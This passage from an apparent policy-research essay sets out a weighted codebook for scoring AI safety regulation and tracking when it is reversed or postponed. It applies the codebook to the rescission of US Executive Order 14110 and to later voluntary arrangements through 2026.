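| One-off task that the agency has completed | 0 |

A duty on companies gets the full weight because it binds people outside the government, who usually face a penalty if they ignore it. A standing duty on an agency gets less because it binds only the state's own staff, and a new head of government can often cancel it with a signature. It still has an effect while it lasts, such as making a ministry test the AI systems it buys. A voluntary arrangement gets less still because either side can leave it without legal penalty. A completed task gets zero weight because withdrawing the instruction to write a report doesn't affect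 a report that is already written. If the agency had not finished the task when the government withdrew the instruction, the coder treats it as an agency duty because the withdrawal stopped the remaining work.

A measure's score is the sum of the weights of its provisions in force, and an event's score is the measure's score after the event minus its score before. An act that turns a binding testing duty on companies into a voluntary commitment scores minus 0.75, because the provision's weight drops from 1 to 0.25.

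New kinds of AI safety measures keep appearing, so a sum suits the field better than the Oxford tracker's average over a fixed set of measures. But in a sum, four voluntary arrangements count as much as one binding duty. A total can also hide differences between parts of a field. *Assessing climate ambition through policy outputs* (Ye, 2025) combined the depth and breadth of policies into one measure for 35 major emitters and found that intensity diverged across policy fields. It is therefore worth keeping the individual scores next to the total.

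Implementation capacity and framing each get a score of minus 1, 0 or plus 1. For capacity, minus 1 means the responsible body lost staff, money or powers, and plus 1 means it gained them. For framing, minus 1 means the government's stated purpose moved away from safety, and plus 1 means it moved towards it. The scale has no finer steps because nobody has a way to weigh ten dismissed engineers against a lost right to inspect, and Knill and colleagues gave the same reason for counting events. If a body loses staff and gains a power at the same time, the coder enters both changes separately. If the facts are unavailable, the coder leaves the entry blank rather than entering 0.

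The weights are the coder's choice. The idea of grading by obligation gives some support for the order of the first three kinds of provision, but not for the distances between them. No study shows that one duty on companies is worth two duties on agencies. Someone who believes that governments shape the AI industry mainly through what they buy could reasonably give both kinds of duty the same weight. The coder should fix the weights before scoring the cases and publish the list of provisions, so that anyone can try other weights and see how the scores change.

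The codebook's weights also ignore precision, so a company's duty to take "reasonable care" counts as much as a duty to run a named test every six months. If a threshold rises so that only half as many companies have to comply, the weight stays at 1. In such cases the coder should at least record a minus without a number, as Knill and colleagues would, because leaving the event out would make the rules look unchanged. A postponed duty also keeps its weight, and the coder has to enter the length of the delay separately.

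### Ten provisions, scored three ways

This example applies the codebook to an invented order with ten provisions. One requires companies to report safety test results for their most capable AI models to a ministry. Four are standing duties on agencies, which must publish a list of the AI systems they use, test a system before buying it, employ an officer responsible for AI, and report on incidents once a year. The other five were tasks with deadlines, such as drafting guidance and holding a consultation, and the agencies have finished all five.

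A new government rescinds the order. Some weeks later it issues a memo that restores two of the agency duties: the public list and the responsible officer.

| Provisions | Weight each | Score before | Score after the rescission | Score after the memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 duty on companies | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 standing duties on agencies | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 completed tasks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
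| Total | | 3.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The order starts at 3.0 and the two restored duties leave 1.0, so the change is minus 2.0.

A coder who counts whole documents records minus 1, because one order is no longer in force, and cannot record a partial restoration. If the memo also counts as a document, it adds 1 and the net change is zero, even though companies no longer have to report anything and two of the four agency duties have permanently ended.

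Counting every provision equally gives a score of minus 8, because ten provisions have become two. But agencies had already finished the tasks in five of the eight lost provisions, so most of the measured loss had little practical effect. This error makes reversals look larger for orders with more short-term tasks.

The three results use different units, so minus 8 is not four times as bad as minus 2.0. As shares of the starting value, the losses are 100 percent for the document count without the memo, 80 percent for the equal count and 67 percent for the weighted score. If the memo does not count as a document, all three results are negative, so any of them shows the direction of the change. Comparing the size of this reversal with another requires choosing one measure, and the choice greatly affects the comparison.

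The other two entries, capacity and framing, depend on facts that are not in the list of provisions. Suppose the officers kept their posts and budgets throughout, so capacity is 0, and the memo presents the restored duties as a way to speed up the government's use of AI without mentioning safety, so framing is minus 1. The coder keeps the three entries separate because adding them would give minus 3.0, the same score as for a government that rescinded the whole order, restored nothing, and kept talking about safety as before.

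## Which date does a change get, and what does the series plot?

The codebook gives each change a sign and a size but no date. Choosing one is hard because a law can take years to go from first draft to first fine, and a coder could defend almost any day along the way. The date largely determines how a postponement appears in the series, because a postponement changes when a duty applies but not its weight.

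### The dates a measure can carry

| Date | What happens that day | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | A newspaper or website prints the plan | When could companies first have heard of it? |
| Proposal | The government publishes a draft or announces the plan | When did the government commit itself in public? |
| Political agreement | The people whose votes are needed settle on a text | When did the result become likely? |
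| Signature or final vote | A president signs the act or a parliament adopts it | Which government is responsible? |
| Publication | The official journal prints the final text | When could everyone read the binding version? |
| Entry into force | The act becomes law | Since when has the rule been on the books? |
| Application | The duty starts to bind | Since when must companies or agencies obey? |
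| First enforcement | A regulator imposes a penalty or orders a change | When did disobedience first have a cost? |

Few measures have all eight. A voluntary agreement may have only a signature. EU laws have most of them, and some steps have two possible dates. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's briefing *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026), negotiators provisionally agreed on 6 May 2026 to postpone the AI Act's duties and the member states confirmed the deal on 13 May, so "political agreement" could mean either day. In a monthly series, this makes no difference unless the two days fall in different months.

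Each provision gets its own date, because one act can contain several provisions. President Ronald Reagan signed the Economic Recovery Tax Act in August 1981, but its five tax changes were due at different times between the third quarter of 1981 and the first quarter of 1984. A single date for the whole act would be wrong for most of those changes. A provision that is repealed or expires also needs an end date.

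### How established trackers choose

The Oxford pandemic tracker dates policies by a rule that Hale, Petherick and colleagues (2023), in *Variation in government responses to COVID-19*, call "Implementation not announcement". Coders entered a school closure from the day the schools closed, even if the minister had announced it a week earlier. The one exception is the indicator for vaccine priority groups, which records the announced list even if no vaccine had arrived.

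In *Digging Deeper*, Alam, Alter and colleagues (2019) built a database of macroprudential policies for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). These policies are rules meant to keep the whole financial system stable. The database too uses the effective date where it differs from the announcement date, because the effective date is more widely available.

Neither rule suits a postponement that a government adopts before the duty starts, because companies do not have to comply either the day before or the day after it takes effect. The Oxford exception is a better guide to framing, where the coder records the words themselves and a new name or purpose takes effect when the government announces it. For capacity, the closest match to "implementation" is the day the staff leave or the power lapses, which can come months after a minister announces the cut.

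Other researchers record more than one date for a change. Global Trade Alert, a database of trade policy changes, lets users filter entries by when a government announced a measure and when it implemented it. Its *Data Center* adds a filter for when the government revoked the measure. Digital Policy Alert gives a measure a timeline. For example, its entry on an EU data protection measure, the *Regulation laying down additional procedural rules relating to the enforcement of GDPR*, begins with a public consultation on 24 February 2023 and runs to a date in April 2027. *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* (Fritz and Giardini, 2025) lists interventions and events among the database's units, so one measure can have many dated events.

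A series on AI safety reversals should copy this structure. The coder stores every date that can be found for each provision, which takes some extra typing, and whoever draws a chart picks the date that fits the question. With eight dates to choose from, however, a researcher can look for the one that gives the preferred result. Suppose a government postpones a duty in October 2029 and loses office in November. The reversal falls under that government if it is plotted by signature date, but under the successor, who had nothing to do with it, if it is plotted by the old application date in 2030. Researchers should therefore write down their question and which date they will use before they see the curve.

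### Changes per month, or the level that results

A flow series plots the changes in each month, and a stock series plots the resulting level, much as a bank statement lists payments and gives a balance.

Alam and colleagues publish both a flow index and a stock. The flow index covers 17 kinds of instrument in 134 countries, and each month gets plus 1 for a tightening, minus 1 for a loosening and 0 for no change. The stock, available for 66 countries, is the average legal limit on the share of a property's price that a bank may lend. If a country lowers that limit from 90 to 80 percent and later to 79, the flow index records two equal tightenings, while the stock goes 90, 80, 79. The codebook's weights reduce this distortion in a flow of AI policy changes but don't eliminate it.

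Flows can also make a lasting reversal look temporary. If a government rescinds an order worth 3.0 and does nothing more, the flow drops to minus 3.0 for one month and then returns to zero, although none of the order's duties has come back. The stock falls by 3.0 and stays down.

To get a stock from flows, the coder adds each month's changes to the previous month's level, so the series needs a starting level. Alam and colleagues warn that their database misses some instruments that countries had introduced before its first month, January 1990. Knill and colleagues' curves for clean air rules add up changes from 1976 onwards, so they show how far the 24 countries moved but not how strict they already were. The tracker that Brotto, Exton and colleagues (2026) describe in *Methodology Note for the WTO-IMF Tariff Tracker* avoids this problem because staff at the IMF and the World Trade Organization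 (WTO) recorded the tariffs that applied in January 2025 and then the changes since. For American AI safety policy, the portfolio of 19 January 2025 could likewise serve as the starting level.

### Three stock series

Because a duty can be law without yet binding anyone, the level of stringency has at least three reasonable definitions.

- **Rules in application** is the sum of the weights of all provisions that bind someone in a given month. A provision enters on its application date and leaves on its repeal or expiry.
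- **Rules enacted** is the sum of the weights of all provisions on the books, whether or not they apply yet. A provision enters when the act enters into force.
- **The gap against the earlier schedule** is rules in application minus what that sum would have been in the same month if the government had left the earlier dates alone.

The WTO already publishes a series based on due dates for its agreement on customs procedures. Developed countries' commitments and a first group of developing countries' commitments count from 22 February 2017, the day the agreement entered into force. The least developed countries' first group counts from a year later. The remaining commitments of developing and least developed countries count from the dates in their own timetables. The figure gives the share of commitments that have fallen due, whether or not customs practice has changed. A count of rules in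 application has the same limit, because it measures duties and not compliance.

A series that plots when rules apply also moves on days when nobody decides anything. If a parliament passes a duty in 2027 that applies from 2030, the line rises in 2030, and a reader may credit the government in office then. Hale and colleagues had a similar problem with countries that set separate rules for vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Their summary indicator follows the rule for the majority, so it can jump when the vaccination rate passes 50 percent, although no government changed a policy that day. They attach a note when this happens, and a chart of rules in application needs the same kind of note.

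### A duty postponed from 2030 to 2032

In an invented example, a law enters into force in June 2027 and contains one binding duty on companies, with weight 1, that is due to apply from 1 January 2030. In February 2029 the government proposes a delay, and in October 2029 parliament moves the application date to 1 January 2032.

| Month | Rules in application | Rules enacted | Gap against the earlier schedule |
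|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027, the law enters into force | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| October 2029, parliament adopts the delay | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| January 2030, the old application date | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| December 2031 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| January 2032, the new application date | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rules-in-application series never falls; it stays at 0 and then rises two years later than planned. The rules-enacted series does not change after 2027. Only the gap shows that, for the 24 months from January 2030 to December 2031, companies were free of a duty they would otherwise have had.

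The size of a postponement, measured in duty-months, is the weight of the duty multiplied by the months of delay. Here it is 1 × 24 = 24 duty-months. A standing duty on an agency, which has a weight of 0.5, would need a four-year delay to reach the same size.

In a real country, other duties start in the meantime, which makes the postponement even harder to see. If five more duties of weight 1 apply from January 2030, the "rules in application" line jumps from 0 to 5 in the month the gap opens, instead of the 6 it would have reached without the postponement. A chart of that line alone would show a sharp increase in the government's demands and no sign of the postponement.

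If parliament had missed the deadline and adopted the delay with effect from 1 March 2030, the duty would have applied for two months. Rules in application would rise to 1 in January and fall back to 0 in March, and the delay would count as 22 duty-months. The delay adopted on time is an almost identical law, but it produces no visible fall.

When a date changes more than once, the coder measures each change against the schedule it replaced. Suppose parliament moves the date again, from 2032 to 1 January 2033. The second delay adds 12 duty-months, bringing the total to 36, which matches the delay from the original date. Measuring both delays against the original schedule would give 24 + 36 = 60 and count the first two years twice. If parliament instead brings the date forward by a year, the coder subtracts 12.

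A repeal has no second date, so its duty-months would grow indefinitely. If parliament abolished the duty in 2031, rules enacted would fall from 1 to 0 and the gap would stay at minus 1. Duty-months are therefore for postponements, and any total that includes repeals needs a stated end month. The unit also counts every month of delay equally, but for a duty to test the most capable AI models, someone might reasonably think that the early months matter more, or the late ones.

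### When companies react before the law does

In the example, all three series are flat throughout 2029. But a company that needed a year to prepare would have started by the beginning of that year, and it might well have stopped as soon as it learned in February that the government wanted a delay. The practical effect could have begun eight months before the delay became law in October.

Economists who study taxes have dealt with this problem for decades. In *Quantitative Effects of Fiscal Foresight*, Leeper, Richter and Walker distinguish two lags. The legislative lag runs from a law's proposal to its signature, and the implementation lag runs from its enactment to when it takes effect. Households and firms can adjust their behaviour during both.

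There is evidence that a policy change can affect behaviour after it is signed but before it takes effect. For each of 70 changes in American federal taxes since the Second World War, Mertens and Ravn (2010), in *Empirical Evidence on the Aggregate Effects of Anticipated and Unanticipated U.S. Tax Policy Shocks*, recorded both the day the president signed the law and the day the tax changed. They classed a change as anticipated if the two dates were more than 90 days apart. About half the changes qualified, with a median wait of six quarters. After an anticipated tax cut was signed but before it started, output, investment and hours worked fell, while consumption stayed roughly constant. Once the cut took effect, the economy expanded. A researcher with only the implementation dates would have missed the initial fall or attributed it to something else.

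Applying the tax findings to AI rules is an analogy. A company that postpones safety testing until a duty is certain faces a similar choice to one that postpones an investment until taxes fall, but the tax data cannot show how many AI developers would postpone testing. Consumption barely moved in those data, so not everything reacts to an expected tax cut. Some developers would presumably test their models anyway, for their own reasons or because a large customer insists.

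The stringency score should not change when a government only proposes a delay. If coders lowered it for every proposal, they would have to raise it again each time one failed, and the series would show reversals that never happened. Coders should still record the proposal date, so that anyone with data on company behavior can test whether companies changed course at the proposal or later.

Mertens and Ravn considered using campaign speeches and parliamentary manoeuvres to estimate when people first expected each tax change. They kept the signature date because it can be applied to all tax changes in the same way and others can reproduce it. They then checked whether the economy had moved before the tax changes they treated as surprises, and found little sign that it had. Leeper and colleagues used market prices instead. Interest on American municipal bonds is mostly exempt from federal income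 tax, so the bonds become more attractive when investors expect taxes to rise, and their prices reflect those expectations. It is hard to think of a price that would reflect expectations about a duty to test AI models in the same way.

The 90-day threshold worked for taxes because most changes took effect either within a month or after more than five months. Only 18 of the 70 fell in between, so moving the threshold slightly would have made little difference. A coder of AI rules would have to look at the actual waiting times before adopting 90 days or any other cutoff.

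### Changes that have no date

Some reversals happen without any act that a coder could look up. For example, a public body stops publishing its quarterly test results without announcing it. Its last report comes out in March 2027, the June report never appears, and the coder notices in September. The best entry records both the last sign of activity (March) and the first missed deadline (June), and the chart plots the change in June and shows the uncertainty. Because agencies are often late, it is sensible to wait until a second deadline passes before coding a reversal. If the body never had a timetable, the coder can only record the interval between its last publication and the day of the check.

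When ministers promise a bill but never introduce it, coders can date its abandonment to the day a minister admits it, the day a deadline named by the government passes, or the end of the parliamentary session for which the government promised the bill. Using the earliest of these dates is a workable rule. Because the bill was never law, none of the three stock series changes. The event appears in the flow as a minus without a number, like the other changes that coders cannot weigh using the codebook.

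When a government withdraws a draft before signature, as happened in the US in May 2026, the withdrawal counts as a reversal only if the government had announced the measure. A draft that was only leaked stays in the database as a withdrawn draft. The direction depends on what the draft would have done, since dropping a plan to loosen the rules leaves them as strict as they were.

When a date is missing, the field stays empty. Global Trade Alert has a setting for keeping entries without an implementation date, so an incomplete entry can remain in the data without appearing in every chart.

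### Entries that change afterwards

Information about government decisions arrives late. The *GTA Data Terms of Use*, from SGEPT, the organisation behind Global Trade Alert, warn of a lag between a government's act and its appearance in the database, and of measures that governments publish late or take through informal channels. These problems probably affect quiet reversals more than new laws, because ministers want people to know about the programmes they launch.

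The most recent months will therefore always appear to have had fewer reversals than they did. Suppose coders found four reversals for 2027 by the end of that year and three more during 2028, and had found five for 2028 by the end of 2028. Comparing seven with five shows a decline that may disappear within months as coders find more reversals for 2028. The fair comparison is four with five, the number known at the end of each year. Global Trade Alert lets users adjust for this reporting lag.

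Definitions also change, as they did between editions of the AI Index. *A Refreshed Taxonomy to Monitor Non-Tariff Measures* (Sancho 2026) reports that in March 2026 Global Trade Alert added ten types of trade measure and reclassified more than 2,000 existing entries. Hale and colleagues reissued their working paper as the data changed, reaching version 15 by June 2023.

The remedy is to also record the date the coder made each entry. The coder adds any correction as a new row, with its own entry date and the source that prompted it, and keeps the old row. Anyone can then redraw the series as it stood on any past day and tell whether a curve moved because a government changed a rule or because a coder learned something.

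## Did rescinding the 2023 US executive order lower stringency?

Rescinding the order lowered stringency, but mainly for federal agencies. When Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, AI companies do not seem to have had any continuing duty to report to the government, because the regulation that would have created one was still a proposal. Of the eight agency duties scored below, four lapsed and four continued. Since June 2026 the same administration has added voluntary arrangements with AI companies, so stringency has started to rise again, though the size of the rise depends on how much weight voluntary commitments are given.

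### What the order required

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers much more than safety, including visas for AI specialists, privacy research and federal hiring. The duties that matter most for this series are in section 4, on safety and security, and section 10, on the government's own use of AI.

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The companies would have to disclose their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters would have to report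 their location and computing power. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether industry can support the national defence.

The codebook weights a provision by whom it binds, and these two bound the Secretary of Commerce. Companies did not have to report until Commerce asked them to. Commerce asked once, in January 2024, but by the time the order was rescinded it had not set up the continuing reports the order called for. Both provisions therefore count as unfinished instructions to an agency, with a weight of 0.5 each. A coder who thinks the burden was always meant for the companies could give each a weight of 1, which changes the result,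 as shown below.

Two more duties had no end date. Commerce had to keep the thresholds up to date, and agencies that regulate critical infrastructure had to assess AI risks in their sectors at least once a year.

Section 10 is harder to code because it worked through another document. It gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, 150 days to issue guidance on how agencies use AI. OMB issued that guidance in March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10. The task was then complete, so it has a weight of 0, but the memo created standing duties. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, large agencies had to set up an AI governance board, and agencies had to apply minimum safeguards wherever their AI affected people's rights or safety. The memo has to be listed as a separate measure, or the data would leave out these duties.

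Most of the other tasks with deadlines resulted in a document. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write companion guides on generative AI for its existing frameworks on AI risk and secure software. The Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on how banks should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks.

### Two orders in three days

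Biden's order was the 59th of 78 items that Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025 in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which a House document reprints. The opening section attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", and does not mention AI. The Federal Register published Trump's order on 28 January, but the series uses the day of signature because the rescission took effect at once.

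Rescinding the order did not cancel what agencies had already done under it. Along with his list, Trump instructed two White House directors to review those actions and "rescind, replace, or amend" them as appropriate. In a March 2025 letter to Congress, he also confirmed that the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks remained in effect. Biden's order had used that emergency as a basis for telling Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who train large models. As with the other reporting duty, the order itself only required an agency to write a rule.

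The second order, of 23 January 2025, dealt only with AI. It set a US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, 2025). The first principle in Biden's 2023 order was that AI "must be safe and secure". The framing entry is therefore minus 1, dated 23 January because the list of 20 January gave no specific reason for dropping the AI order.

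Trump's advisers then had to find every action under the old order that might conflict with the new policy, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". The only actions singled out by name were OMB's two memos on AI, which OMB had 60 days to revise. It would therefore be wrong to code every product of Biden's order as zero from 20 January, and a coder has to look up what happened to each one.

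### A survey, a proposal and an empty place in the code

Agencies went further in applying the reporting duty to companies than any other part of the order. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop models covered by the duty. It then proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September.

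Under the proposal, companies above the thresholds would have notified the bureau every quarter of large training runs and clusters, including any planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about security measures, ownership of the weights and red-team results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that stopped this work would have had to confirm that it had stopped for seven more quarters.

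The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below the 10²⁶ threshold. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if 15 companies shared it equally. The proposal was also slightly narrower than the order it implemented, because a cluster would have counted only if its machines were networked at more than 300 gigabits per second, compared with 100 in the order.

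In November 2024, AGORA's entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) listed the rule as proposed, not final. The rule would have become section 702.7 of Title 15 of the federal regulations. On 20 July 2026, part 702 still ended at section 702.6 in *Title 15* of the eCFR, the continuously updated online edition of those regulations. The government appears to have published neither a final rule nor a notice withdrawing the proposal.

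This reversal has no clear date. Like a dropped bill, it enters the flow series as a negative change with no magnitude. January 2025 is the most sensible month for the entry, because the order that the rule was meant to carry out ended then. The note should say that the date is an inference and that no one could confirm the rule's absence from the regulatory code until much later.

The power behind the AI rule survived the rescission, because Part 702 still contains the general duty to answer the Bureau of Industry and Security's surveys and the consequences of refusing. The bureau cites the same part and the same 1950 act for another mandatory survey. In 2025 it also asked, in the notice *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, to extend its approval for the form of data collection that the AI rule would have used, with an estimated 28,000 respondents.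 Commerce could therefore send AI developers another mandatory survey without a new law, but it is no longer instructed to. For implementation capacity, the entry for the bureau's powers is 0.

Section 10.2 of the order set up a task force to speed up the recruitment of AI specialists across the government. The rescission removed the task force's mandate, which counts as minus 1 for capacity. The number of specialists who left afterwards is a separate entry, and a coder without staff figures should leave it blank.

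### The memos came back, with some changes

On 3 April 2025, ten days past its 60-day deadline, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21. It also replaced M-24-18, the companion memo on buying AI, with M-25-22. The old memos had remained in force until then, although the order that called for them had been rescinded.

Most of the rules for agencies' use of AI survived. Under M-25-21, agencies still need a chief AI officer and still have to test and monitor AI uses that could seriously affect people, and large agencies still need a governance board. Each agency also still publishes a yearly inventory of its AI uses. Biden's order had based the inventory on a statute, the Advancing American AI Act, so rescinding the order could not end the inventory.

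Biden's order had listed "assessing and mitigating disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination" among the practices that OMB's guidance should require. The new memo dropped that from its minimum practices, which is another decrease in stringency of unspecified size. The change belongs in the series under the codebook, which includes every provision of a listed measure, but someone interested only in catastrophic risks might leave it out.

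The new memo also cancelled the old safeguards, which agencies had to have in place by 1 December 2024, and gave agencies 365 days to introduce the new version. One duty with a weight of 0.5 therefore stopped binding for twelve months, or 6 duty-months. The event included this small postponement, though it is usually described as one memo replacing another. It is the only point in the American case where the line for rules in application dips and then recovers.

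### Guidance that nobody had to withdraw

NIST published both companion guides in July 2024 and did not withdraw them when the order was rescinded. They were voluntary before and after, so they don't affect the measured change in stringency, whatever weight a coder gives them.

These documents are more likely to be revised than withdrawn. *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), by the law firm Akin Gump, explains that the administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, followed from the January order. The plan's recommendations include having NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework. This recommendation changes nothing until NIST acts on it. If NIST does, the coder should compare the two versions to see whether any testing advice was also removed. If none was, only the framing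 entry changes.

The table shows how the provisions score.

| Provision | Weight | After the rescission |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce must require reports from developers of very large models | 0.5 | Lost |
| Commerce must require reports from owners of very large clusters | 0.5 | Lost |
| Commerce must keep the thresholds up to date | 0.5 | Lost |
| Regulators must assess AI risks to critical infrastructure every year | 0.5 | Lost |
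| Agencies must have a chief AI officer | 0.5 | Kept, restated in April 2025 |
| Large agencies must have an AI governance board | 0.5 | Kept, restated in April 2025 |
| Agencies must apply minimum safeguards to AI that affects people | 0.5 | Kept, restated more narrowly and with a later date |
| Agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses | 0.5 | Kept, required by statute |
| Finished tasks, such as the guides on generative AI | 0 | No change |

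The measures on this list score 4.0 before the rescission and 2.0 after it. The loss is exactly half partly because the list leaves out provisions whose state in January 2025 is harder to establish. For example, NIST still had its guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful models in draft. Commerce had to write guidance on detecting and labelling AI-generated content and update it periodically. The White House had to coordinate steps to make security guidelines for critical infrastructure mandatory. If a coder adds these three at 0.5 each and counts all of them as lost, the loss becomes 3.5 out of 5.5, or 64 percent. A complete coding of the order would probably show a loss above 50 percent, since the restated duties are concentrated in the one section that OMB took over.

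### From June 2026 the line rises

For more than a year after the new memos, the formal level stayed at 2.0. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models, called covered models, before release. Access is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days, but the White House called off the signing in May. The government finalised the access framework around the start of August.

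Voluntary access has a weight of 0.25 whether the period is 30 or 90 days, so the cut from 90 days in the draft to 30 in the signed version does not change the total. The cut counts as a reversal only if the White House had publicly announced the 90-day period.

The clause ruling out mandatory licensing scores 0 because it removed no duty, as the United States had no licensing scheme for AI models. Companies can learn from it what to expect from this administration, but a later president could cancel it as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's order.

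On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes it in *What's In A Name?* (2026) as a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for the most advanced models. A separate White House order that day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), replaced "AI" with "SI" in official language and put no duties on companies. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The companies promised to introduce internal controls that track what their models can do, create teams for this, work with independent outside auditors, and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams.

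The accord has one addressee and four actions, so it adds four provisions at 0.25 each, or 1.0. This count is generous, because a company could hardly run the controls without the team, and a coder who treats the accord as a single arrangement would add only 0.25. There is some reason to give it a weight above zero, though. Arnold & Porter point out that such commitments can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. That would matter mostly in lawsuits, where courts ask whether a company took reasonable care.

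The accord gets plus 1 on framing because its stated subject is control over powerful models, which is a move back towards safety. The preference for voluntary measures did not change. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's approach of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

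In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Trump had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The force is to coordinate federal work so that America continues to lead the world in AI. This restates the purpose of the January 2025 order, so framing stays at 0. A new coordinating body could raise capacity, but its title and membership are not evidence of staff, money or powers, so the capacity entry stays blank until someone finds figures.

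The Justice Department followed with its own task force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as foreign states, transnational criminal organisations and fraudsters who might compromise American AI technology. The task force protects AI companies more than it constrains them, and it imposes none of the requirements that Biden's order had placed on developers. It stays off the list unless a coder reads "safety" to include protecting the technology from theft and abuse.

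In early December, iDNES.cz reported that company representatives had met members of the government to discuss how to proceed. The companies agreed to create their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. The independent committee, which will also assess whether companies keep to the accord, is to meet by 31 January 2027. These new deadlines make the accord more precise but no more binding. They also give coders something to check, because a missed deadline, such as the committee not having met by February 2027, can reveal a quiet reversal.

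The table below gives both levels over the whole period, using the codebook's weights. The accord's internal controls count as applying from the date of signature because they have no later start date.

| Date | Event | On the books | In application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 January 2025 | Biden's order still in force | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump rescinds it | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 April 2025 | OMB replaces its memos | 2.0 | 1.5 |
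| 3 April 2026 | New safeguards start to bind agencies | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs the order on voluntary access | 2.25 | 2.0 |
| Around 1 August 2026 | Government finalises the access framework | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the accord | 3.25 | 2.5 |

By early December 2026, the stringency level on the books was 0.75 below its level under Biden. The shortfall is 1.5 if the accord counts as a single arrangement, and 2.0 if promises count for nothing. If the two lost reporting instructions count as duties on companies at 1 each, the starting level rises to 5.0 and each of these shortfalls grows by 1.0. The change is negative in all of these versions. It would be positive only if the coder gave a voluntary commitment by a leading AI company nearly as much weight as a legal instruction to a federal agency. That weighting isn't absurd, given how few companies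 build the most advanced models, but it depends on how well companies keep their promises, and the accord is too new to test that.

### Was anything binding on companies ever in force?

Some people argue that rescinding the order removed little because it put hardly any binding rules on companies. The order's provisions mostly support this argument. AGORA's entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* marks the order as defunct and as applying primarily to the government rather than the private sector. Section 4.2 directed Commerce to demand reports from companies, but Commerce sent one survey to a handful of them and then proposed a rule that never took effect. The rules for cloud providers also depended on further rulemaking.

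For a time in 2024, the order did place a binding duty on companies, which had to answer a survey or face legal consequences. The survey reached the companies whose models mattered most. A stock series that starts in 2023 would show this duty as a brief bump. The companies had already answered by January 2025, so the rescission could not undo that disclosure. The rescission also removed real duties from agencies. Infrastructure regulators, for example, no longer have to look at AI risks every year.

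Someone could accept most of this and still argue that the rescission lowered future stringency, because Trump revoked the order before it had produced its most important rules. The order's text supports this argument, since it set out several steps from advice towards obligation. One is the proposed reporting rule. Another is section 4.3, under which Homeland Security would build NIST's risk framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and the White House would then coordinate work to make those guidelines mandatory. A report on chemical, biological and nuclear risks was also to recommend ways to regulate the training and release of AI models, including requirements for safety evaluations.

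The effect the proposed reporting rule would have had is much less certain. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and the Biden administration did not finalise the rule in its remaining 101 days. If a new administration had finalised it in time for the notification date of 15 April 2025, companies above the thresholds would have faced seven quarterly deadlines by early December 2026. If that had taken until early 2026, they would have faced three or four. The order could also have been challenged in court, or Commerce could have raised the thresholds, as the order allowed. The gap series from the previous section cannot resolve this uncertainty, because a proposed rule has no application date. A coder can record that the government dropped the proposal, but any number for its effect would be a forecast.

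The reporting rule would also have done less than its supporters sometimes imply. It would have given officials more information but no power to delay or block the release of a model with alarming test results. They might have used that information to write stricter rules later, but this is again a forecast.

The 2026 arrangement that replaced it offers more than Biden's order did in one respect, because 30 days with a model before release lets government testers run their own tests instead of relying on the company's account in a quarterly report. But companies can refuse a request for access under the 2026 arrangement, whereas they were required to answer the survey they received in 2024.

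## Did renaming the US and UK AI safety institutes change what they do?

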